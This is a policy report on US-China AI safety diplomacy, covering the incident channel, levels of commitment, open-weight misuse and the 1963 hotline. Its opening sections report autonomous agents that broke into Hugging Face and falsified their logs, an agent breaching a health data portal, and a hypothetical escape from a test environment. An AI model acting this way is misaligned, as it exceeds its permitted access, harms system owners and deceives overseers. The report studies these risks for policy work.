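# Frontier AI safety talks between rival states: incident hotlines, information sharing and misuse of open-weight models

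## What the talks are about and what counts as a commitment

Frontier AI safety talks are discussions between governments about the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems: accidents, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and systems that escape their operators' control. The highest-stakes talks are between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Their officials held a first formal dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, which achieved little. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. The U.S. government calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, while the Chinese government calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

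### Why rivals would discuss safety at all

The US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a source of military and economic power, and President Donald Trump has said of the contest with China that "whoever wins AI wins". They still have a reason to talk, because a model can do damage outside the country that built it. Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. A gang could use an American model to break into Chinese banks as well as American ones.

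Leading in AI gives a country some protection. The American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it let selected organisations use the model to harden their systems before others could attack them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that no Chinese institution was among them. Patched software also doesn't protect against a pathogen designed with a model's help, and the leading country has no control over how carefully its rival's laboratories work.

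Accidents also cross borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a recent safety exercise in which nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and falsified logs of their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally, but if the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to work out whether an American company had lost track of its software or an American agency was attacking them.

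In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), US and Chinese security experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked. An article in Lawfare imagines a smaller case, in which an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea and the US military wants to tell its Chinese counterpart that the system's behavior is unintended. The rivalry is the reason to talk in this case, since an ally would probably assume the malfunction was an accident.

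The main doubt about such talks is whether two competitors can keep them separate from their competition. Singer says the Chinese delegation came to Geneva hoping to get US export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that if Washington used the talks to press China over its freely downloadable models, Chinese officials would suspect an indirect attempt to hold their companies back. Others think the two countries can compete and still cooperate on safety. ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) summarises Daniel Castro's argument that technical cooperation on AI is comparable to US-Soviet work on nuclear safety during the Cold War and needs no shared laws. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants tighter controls on technology exports to China but says that tightening them would not preclude cooperation on safety.

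The shared-risk argument shows that each government gains when the other is careful, but it is much less clear how much either would give up for that. A government loses little by sending a warning but could lose a lead by holding back a model, so its willingness to agree depends largely on what exactly it would have to do.

### The models and the people in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. China and the United States both accepted a version of this definition in November 2023, in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). Claude Mythos was a frontier model when Anthropic announced it. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, but it keeps its abilities, so an agreement that covered only frontier models would eventually stop covering some dangerous ones.

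A frontier AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model produces. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, which official statements mostly call "open-source". For example, a student might copy a Chinese company's model onto a rented server in Brazil and retrain it on her own data, as its makers intended. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and the Trump administration encourages American companies to publish such models too.

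A non-state actor is a person or group outside government control, such as a criminal gang that uses a model to attack banks. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said after a leaders' meeting in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such actors from getting hold of powerful models. The category suits both governments because neither belongs to it. In practice, state and non-state actors can be hard to tell apart. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' findings that groups associated with states are using AI tools in cyber operations, and a government can deny any link with such a group.

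Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" in a strict sense, to mean that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In a looser sense, it means that an AI system acts outside its operators' authority in ways they cannot promptly stop. The looser sense is more useful for diplomacy, because a government that waited for a strict loss of control before warning others would warn them too late. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of the looser kind and falls far short of the strict one.

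### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Most people reach a closed frontier model through servers that its developer controls, so the developer can filter requests and answers, watch for signs of misuse and close an offender's account. It can also withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, after the US government restricted foreign access to it in June 2026.

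None of this works once the weights are on someone else's machine. The weights are a file, and anyone who has copied it can run the model without sending requests to the developer. Deleting the original from a website doesn't remove the copies. Nobody keeps a complete list of them, and each holder can make more.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model still refuses them when its weights are released. But someone who holds the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, describes the safeguards as "relatively easy to remove" and the spread of risk after release as irreversible. Researchers are trying to make models that resist such tampering or lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place, though even complete success would protect only future models.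 Bengio and colleagues find that filtering harmful material out of the training data shows promise, while methods that make a finished model "unlearn" a subject have proved hard to make robust.

If a closed model's weights are stolen, they can spread as an open model's do. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations that predates the September agreement, lists the spread of stolen weights across global networks among the events that would call for an urgent message between the two governments. The message would help them prepare for misuse but would not bring the weights back. Published weights can't be recalled either, so a promise to restrict a model is most useful before its release.

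### Hotlines, exchanges, confidence-building and arms control

Press reports tend to conflate several things that governments might agree on. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports a speech in which Bessent distinguished two of them: a direct channel for either side to promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, and an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release.

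The channel, which the press calls a hotline, is for urgent messages and should go unused most of the time. It needs someone competent to answer in time. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which draws on Reuters, gives two possible uses: warning of a rogue AI system anywhere in the world, and telling the other government that an autonomous system's action was not an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, gave VOA an example of a case for the hotline, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

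Information sharing takes place at scheduled meetings, where officials and engineers compare how they test models, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Speed hardly matters. The difficulty is deciding what to disclose, because a specialist who explains how to find a model's dangerous abilities may also be explaining how to use them.

"Confidence-building measure" is a broader term, defined by a measure's purpose. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, defines such measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce opacity and help rivals communicate, in order to lower tensions and the risk of accidental escalation. Other definitions also include politically binding steps, which a government promises to carry out without making them law. Hotlines, regular exchanges on testing and advance notice of military exercises can all be confidence-building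 measures, and none of them requires a state to give up a capability.

Arms control limits what a state may build, own or use. Applied to AI, it might cap the computing power used to train a model or forbid companies from publishing certain weights. Lonergan does not count the September 2026 dialogue and channel as arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development and would include no enforcement or verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement).

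Analysts disagree about whether the talks should aim higher. McGuire has written that one goal should be agreements that constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly, which would be a mild form of arms control. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, proposes a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals ask too much for now. They want a steady exchange between technical experts, with no trading of concessions, and would leave red lines until some trust has returned. The analysts disagree less about what is achievable. McGuire said after the September summit that its limited results may be close to the most that the relationship can accommodate.

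### Five levels of commitment

What exists on paper or in practice after the talks is a better test of commitment than official announcements, because governments describe almost any outcome as an agreement.

| Level | What must exist | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Meeting | Officials of both governments have met to discuss the subject | The Geneva session on AI in May 2024 |
| 2. Shared principle | Both governments have publicly endorsed the same statement | The 2024 US-Chinese statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
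| 3. Working procedure | Named offices know what to send, when and by what route, and have used or tested the route | The Moscow-Washington hotline |
| 4. Political obligation with reporting | Each government has promised to report on set matters at set times, and the reports arrive | The yearly data returns under the Biological Weapons Convention |
| 5. Treaty with verification | A legally binding text is in force and includes agreed means of checking compliance | The Chemical Weapons Convention, with its international inspectors |

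The scale measures how firmly an outcome binds a government, not how much good it does. A tested hotline could prevent a war that a declaration of principle would not, and two governments can run one without agreeing on any principle. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the AI talks stop short of a binding treaty and even of shared norms, so they would not consider a low place on the scale a failure.

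Unofficial talks between experts, which diplomats call Track II, do not reach even the first level, because the participants cannot bind anyone. They can still matter. For example, the experts in AsiaOne's report belong to a dialogue that helps inform the official one.

A government may endorse a shared principle without giving anything up. MacCarthy and Schonander observe of the nuclear statement that neither country's decision to keep humans in charge depended on the other doing the same; the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement. Each government publicly stated what it had already decided for its own reasons. The statement is useful because each side can hold the other to it, but it is weak evidence that the talks changed anyone's conduct.

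Legal form has limited weight near the top of the scale. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty, but it has no inspectors, so it fails the test for level five. It reaches level four only for members that submit their yearly returns.

The AI incident channel shows how much work it takes to move from level two to level three. In September the White House said that the two countries had agreed to set one up, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Triolo told VOA that this would require rules in each country that make the major AI companies report serious incidents to their own government, a threshold that both governments accept for passing the news on, and probably technical staff to handle it. In November Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up. A channel at that stage is a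 declared intention, and it belongs at level two until the offices exist and a message has gone through.

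## The safety topics rival governments have put forward, 2023 to 2026

The US and Chinese governments first agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023 and agreed to set up the incident channel almost three years later. For most of the time in between, they did not formally discuss AI safety. Leaders and officials have named a fair number of topics, but the texts both governments have endorsed are only a few sentences long. Most of the detail comes from one side's interviews or from unnamed people close to the talks.

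### San Francisco and Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the session as "setting up the table", with no immediate results in view.

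The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, although other offices usually handle technical negotiations on AI governance. Four agencies supported the department, including the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the Chinese internet. Geopolitechs infers that Chinese officials saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations with the United States, much as they had used climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

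The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China, but did not publish details. According to Geopolitechs, they probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese delegation objected strongly to US restrictions on China's AI sector, such as export controls on AI chips. Chinese officials also wanted the United Nations to be central to writing the rules, and standards that rest on broad consensus. The Americans did not endorse a central role for the UN and were wary of the words "rules" and "standards".

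Afterwards each government published its own account. The Americans called the discussions "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". They issued no joint statement and announced no joint project.

Both governments said they wanted to continue the talks, and Geopolitechs once reported that they had agreed to a second round, but none followed for two years. Geopolitechs attributes the gap to the Trump administration, which showed little enthusiasm for safety talks and focused on chip exports and access to computing power. That accounts for 2025 but not for the Biden administration's last eight months, after the Geneva talks. The Chinese delegation had left Geneva without any relief from export controls, so it may have seen little reason to return soon.

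Opinions differ on whether the Geneva meeting led to anything. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, another newsletter article from AI Safety in China, credits the meeting with the nuclear statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024. The timing allows for this, but the two leaders announced the statement at their own summit, and the public accounts of Geneva don't mention nuclear weapons as a subject of agreement.

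### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. He did not name any topics. The White House had made no formal announcement when Geopolitechs covered the news, so the American account came from television interviews.

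Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the visit, along with those on trade and investment. He thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months.

Trump was less sure. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he said that they had talked about it and that "it is a little hard" to propose guardrails to a competitor, but that he wanted some.

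Chinese officials hinted at a wider agenda than Bessent's. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should hold a "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off". Such an agenda would cover how carefully each country's own companies work, which has little to do with criminals and terrorists.

Chinese scholars were more specific, though they don't speak for the government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and suggested narrow subjects: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, AI emergency drills, shared terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted the two governments to build on the nuclear statement with agreed red lines, and to assess risks such as loss of control over AI agents and misuse by terrorists. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University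 supported exchanges on incident reporting and evaluation methods as long as they were reciprocal. She wrote that China would not accept a place in frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", and warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models.

Xiao's list is close to what officials were discussing by the autumn. This suggests that the two governments started with the subjects that were already least controversial. It doesn't show that she influenced the officials, since many people on both sides had been proposing the same things.

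### The September session and its two texts

China and the United States restarted their AI talks as part of their trade talks. Their economic and trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) appeared during the meetings. On 24 September a Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesman said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

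The ministry gave a little more detail four days later, in a statement reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry said Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks for their countries, would set up the AI dialogue and had already held a first session on AI's risks and benefits. It listed the consensus on AI among the results of the trade round.

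By then, trade negotiators were leading the talks instead of diplomats and security officials. This helps because the trade teams meet often (September's round was their eighth) and report to people close to both presidents. But they also bargain over tariffs and technology, so either side could come to treat a safety promise as one more thing to trade.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump had written on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too. Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

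The US and Chinese governments each published their own list of results. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its lines on AI. The Chinese list is an eight-point consensus. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives its AI points in English, and the Taiwanese news report *11月AI對話…中美推風險通報機制 置更廣泛交流框架中* (聯合新聞網, 2026) quotes the Chinese wording of the lines on the dialogue.

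| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | The "next exchange" will occur "by November 2026" | The next dialogue is "to be held in November" |
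| Incident channel | The countries "agreed to establish" a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The sides "agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Choice of term | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | The text says "artificial intelligence" throughout |

The two versions are so similar that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft. Both describe the purpose of the talks in almost the same words and treat the channel as not yet established.

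The dates differ slightly. "By November" in the American text can mean before the month begins or before it ends, while the Chinese text commits both sides to November itself. The Ministry of Commerce's statement of 28 September said "before the end of November", which fits either reading, so a session in November would have satisfied everyone. The American text also refers only to an "exchange", a looser word than "dialogue" that could describe a conversation between the presidents.

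The White House and the Chinese government disagree about whether they settled on a name for the technology. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence" (SI). The Foreign Ministry replied that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept its own term. Trump wants the new term in all US documents because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake to him, so he seems to be renaming the whole technology. There is no sign that the White House uses "SI" to mean only the most powerful systems. If it did, a serious incident with an ordinary model would fall outside the American version of the channel.

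Neither text mentions weapons, cyberattacks, open-weight models or model testing, and neither defines an incident. To learn which dangers the governments had in mind, readers have to rely on separate accounts from officials and journalists.

### What the November agenda might have been

The fullest description of an agenda came on 2 October from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. According to 聯合新聞網, it cited people involved in the talks on the Chinese side. They wanted to agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They also wanted to settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and with what information. Finally, they wanted to make AI governance part of the wider exchanges between the two countries, with China participating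 fully and other states being heard.

State media don't usually publish such briefings by accident, so the account probably reflects what Chinese negotiators wanted people to expect. But it is a press report of one side's wishes, based on unnamed sources, and the American side had not published an agenda when the report appeared.

They start with definitions because the two governments can't coordinate a response to a major risk if they don't agree on what one is. An incident channel would soon run into this problem. For example, a company might describe an agent's escape from its test environment as a minor bug, while officials in the other country describe it as a loss of control.

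The closest American counterpart is Bessent's speech of 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carries a Reuters report of the speech. Besides the channel and the exchange on testing models before release, Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Only the incident channel clearly appears in both his speech and the Chinese account. The Chinese account did not mention testing before release, and Bessent did not mention a common scale of risks.

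Some outsiders hoped the talks would go further. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri writes that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's exchange on testing would be a step towards that, but it would only require each side to describe its own practice. Abiri's subject would lead to duties for companies in both countries.

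### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge to cooperate more on AI and drug controls. The article appeared before the US government had published its own account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

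Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua's sentence about human control is consistent with this but doesn't mention the military. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

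Trump made his own announcement on 20 November, telling reporters at the White House that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a US public radio report, treats this as a significant change, because Trump had insisted that regulation would hold back American companies and help China. He had been reluctant to add guardrails in September for that reason. The change is smaller compared with his position in May, when he said that guardrails were hard to agree on with a competitor but that he wanted some.

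Nobody had published the content of these guardrails when KJZZ reported the remark, and it was not known when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg story, adds only that Trump had told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations. He may have meant the military understanding that Bessent described on the same day, the incident channel, or something new that officials had yet to work out.

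Of these possibilities, a rule about military decisions would not affect AI companies, while joint rules on testing would change their daily work. Until one of the governments publishes a text, the remark shows only that Trump is now willing to use the word, and it can't count as a shared principle on the scale of commitments.

### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. A Taiwanese report of 21 November, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives the date as 27 November and says that both sides had formally confirmed it. The date comes from this one report. The two sides' teams had been settling the agenda and participant list in person and online. A caption in Caixin's commentary, published three days before the planned session, still describes the next dialogue as due in November.

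The Taiwanese report and the Caixin caption, both published after the Shenzhen summit, treat the dialogue as still to come. One could still argue that the summit was the promised exchange, since the Korea Times read the White House's "by November" as a reference to it and Bessent had said that the meeting there would advance the dialogue. If no separate session followed, the White House could say that it had kept its promise of an exchange, but the Chinese government would find it harder to say the same because it had promised a dialogue between officials.

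In September the teams discussed risks and benefits in general terms. A November session would have been their first chance to take up definitions, reporting rules or testing. If it did not take place, those subjects remain proposals. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit of major economies, which Trump was to host at his resort in Miami.

### The topics and how far each has got

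The table sorts the topics by who raised them. The levels run from 1 (a meeting) to 5 (a treaty with verification), and "none" means no confirmed meeting of officials on that specific subject.

| Topic | Who raised it, when and in what words | Kind of evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected model behaviour | Chinese negotiators, October 2026: which behaviours count as a serious loss of control | State media citing unnamed people; reported by 聯合新聞網 | None |
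| Autonomous weapons | Bessent, 20 November 2026: AI not to be "autonomous for major military actions" | Official, US only; Xinhua's account is more general | 1 |
| Misuse of open models | Bessent, May 2026: make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", with no mention of open models as such | Official, US only | None |
| Cyberattacks | Bessent, 20 November 2026: "dangerous" Chinese models in use in cyberattacks | Official complaint, US only | None |
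| Testing practice | Bessent, 10 November 2026: "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" | Official US expectation for the talks | None |
| Incident channel | Both governments, September 2026: a "communication channel" for incidents | Official texts from both | 2 |
| Human control of AI in general | Xi, September and November 2026: AI "under human control"; Bessent, 10 November: "human judgment firmly in command" | Official statements, made separately | 1 |
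| Human control of nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi, November 2024: "maintain human control" over decisions to use them | Official statement by both leaders | 2 |

No topic has gone beyond the second level. Neither of the two that reached it would require a government to change what its companies build. Both countries already had a policy of keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, and an incident channel adds a duty to pass on news.

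The levels for autonomous weapons and for human control in general are the least certain, because Bessent and Xi may have been describing the same agreement in different words. If the Chinese government published a sentence like Bessent's, autonomous weapons would move up to level two without any new negotiation.

Misuse of open models is the hardest topic to match to what governments have said. Bessent's phrase about non-state actors could refer to stolen closed models as well as open ones, and non-state actors in effect already have any model that anyone can download. An official who raised open-weight models by name would be bringing up a Chinese export success, and would have to explain why the US government encourages American companies to publish such models.

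### Chips and other complaints

China still objects to the export controls it complained about in Geneva, but the US government has kept the issue out of the new forums. At the May summit the presidents chartered a Board of Trade to manage tariffs on "non-sensitive goods". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis of the summit, *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, that phrase appears to leave advanced chips, AI and export controls "outside the room". AI got its own dialogue in September, but chips did not.

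On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new rule also covers data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. According to Mint's account of Bloomberg's reporting, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the safety talks for the United States, therefore also runs one of the two bodies behind the measure that Chinese officials most resent.

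He sees no conflict in this. He thinks that American laboratories need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the understanding on military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but added that the Chinese would then make their own. Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, which Bessent called the most advanced chip they could get with a licence.

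The Chinese government takes nearly the opposite view. In a speech on 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked for more dialogue on AI and opposed treating technology too readily as a matter of security and politics, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a Vietnamese radio report. After the new rule, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. China can also withhold materials used in electronics, such as gallium and germanium. It had suspended its ban on exporting these two to the United States only until late November.

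The disagreement is partly about which topics belong in safety talks. If computing power determines how dangerous a model can become, then chip controls are a safety measure, and an American negotiator has no reason to bargain them away. Chinese officials believe the controls exist to keep China behind. If they are right, holding safety talks that exclude the controls would mean asking China to cooperate with a policy against its own industry. Chinese negotiators want to discuss AI governance as part of the wider relationship, possibly to bring chips back in, although that reason doesn't appear in the published account of their agenda.

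Still, the Shenzhen summit went ahead three days after the new rule, and the Chinese side pledged more cooperation on AI. This is fairly weak evidence that the two governments can keep the subjects separate, because the Chinese side gave up very little by making the pledge. A chip dispute would be a harder test if it arose when one side owed the other a report about an accident.

### Bletchley, the United Nations and Russia

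The two governments have also discussed AI in larger groups. Both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain in November 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi met. The UN General Assembly adopted by consensus an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI skills that July. None of these texts is binding, and they mainly show that each country will accept general principles when most of the world does.

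Chinese officials still prefer to govern AI through the UN. On 28 September 2026 a journalist suggested to the Foreign Ministry that the new dialogue looked more like an American idea than a Chinese one, since it dealt only with safety and warnings, while China had always wanted ethical rules and a wider group of countries. The Hong Kong news agency 經濟通 gives the full question in *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*. The spokesman, Guo, did not dispute the comparison and answered that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to talk with the United States. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) includes his reply but not the journalist's comparison.

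In November the US government signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service). A dialogue between two governments is also rather exclusive, which may be why Chinese officials keep presenting it as an addition to the UN's work.

Russia has played a small part. It did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, and in December 2023 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that the United States supported and on which China abstained. President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first meeting of all three. According to KJZZ, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. KJZZ's report mentions no Russian proposal on AI. Sun, the Tsinghua scholar, would like Russia, Britain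 and France to join the US-Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

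## How crisis hotlines between rivals have worked

The best-documented precedent for an AI incident channel is the hotline the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1963. Leaders used it during wars and other crises, and officials gradually added rules about what each side had to report. The United States and China also have crisis hotlines, but Chinese officials have often left American calls unanswered.

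### The delays of October 1962

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had no direct link, so they bargained through embassies, intermediaries and radio broadcasts.

On 26 October, Khrushchev (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, proposed that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet ships would stop carrying weapons there and Soviet military specialists would have no reason to stay. A messenger delivered the letter to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington), and embassy staff translated it and cabled the text. A note on another copy, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), shows that the letter went to the White House at 9:15 that evening, more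 than eleven hours after the embassy received it.

A tougher message soon followed. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes Kennedy and his advisers comparing the contradictory letters and guessing at what the Soviet leaders wanted. On 28 October Khrushchev broadcast his agreement to a settlement. Kennedy replied at once, before the official text had reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

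The idea of a direct line was older than the crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested it to American officials. Both governments proposed versions in 1962, but the Soviet version was part of a programme of general disarmament, and Soviet negotiators would not separate the two, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. After the crisis, the United States proposed the line as a separate measure. The Soviet government accepted in April 1963, and the two sides signed an agreement on 20 June.

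### A teleprinter instead of a telephone

The short *Memorandum of Understanding* (Federation of American Scientists, 1963) required each government to keep its end of the line working and promptly deliver any message to its own leader, but neither had to reply. It doesn't define an emergency, because the American negotiators thought it unnecessary to list the possible cases in advance.

Most of the detail is in an annex on equipment. A cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters, which send and print typed text. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and each translated what it received. Each government also sent the other, through the embassies, the tapes needed to decode its messages.

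The original proposal was for a telephone. Simon and Simon explain that officials chose writing because a live conversation could lead to hasty decisions, angry outbursts and mistranslations. Jack Matlock, a former US ambassador to Moscow, told The World (2013) that writing something down tends to take some of the emotion out of it. Writing also let each leader consult advisers before answering.

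Operators have tested the Washington-Moscow hotline every hour since it opened, according to the History channel's article *In case of emergency the Washington Moscow hotline turns 50*. *High-Stakes Hotline*, an article in the local American newspaper 27 East, adds that the US operators sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain as tests. When a real message came in, they translated it and sent both versions to the White House. If it warned of an imminent disaster, they would telephone the gist first. The hourly tests kept the operators in practice and meant that a fault would probably be found before anyone needed the line.

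### Twenty messages in six days

Leaders first used the line in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The United States supported Israel, while the Soviet Union supported Egypt and Syria. The US Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that a message from Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin arrived in Washington at 7:59 a.m. Kosygin wanted the fighting to stop and asked the United States to put pressure on Israel. President Johnson sent his answer at 8:57, and it reached Moscow two minutes later (Johnson, 1967, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*).

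Johnson and Kosygin exchanged 19 messages in six days, and the line also carried a copy of a telegram between their foreign ministers. The exchange closest to the line's purpose came on 8 June, after an attack on the USS Liberty, an American ship in the Mediterranean. US military movements in response could have looked like intervention in the war, so Johnson told Kosygin what had happened. Simon and Simon find that Kosygin first learned of the incident from this message and passed the information on to Egypt.

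Two days earlier, Johnson had used the line to object to Soviet press claims that American aircraft were fighting for Israel. He reminded Kosygin that the Soviets knew where the American carriers were. Soviet officials checked with their own ships and found no sign that American planes had taken part. The claims then disappeared from the Soviet press, but Kosygin never told Johnson what the officials had found, and American diplomats spent days rebutting a charge that the Soviet government no longer believed.

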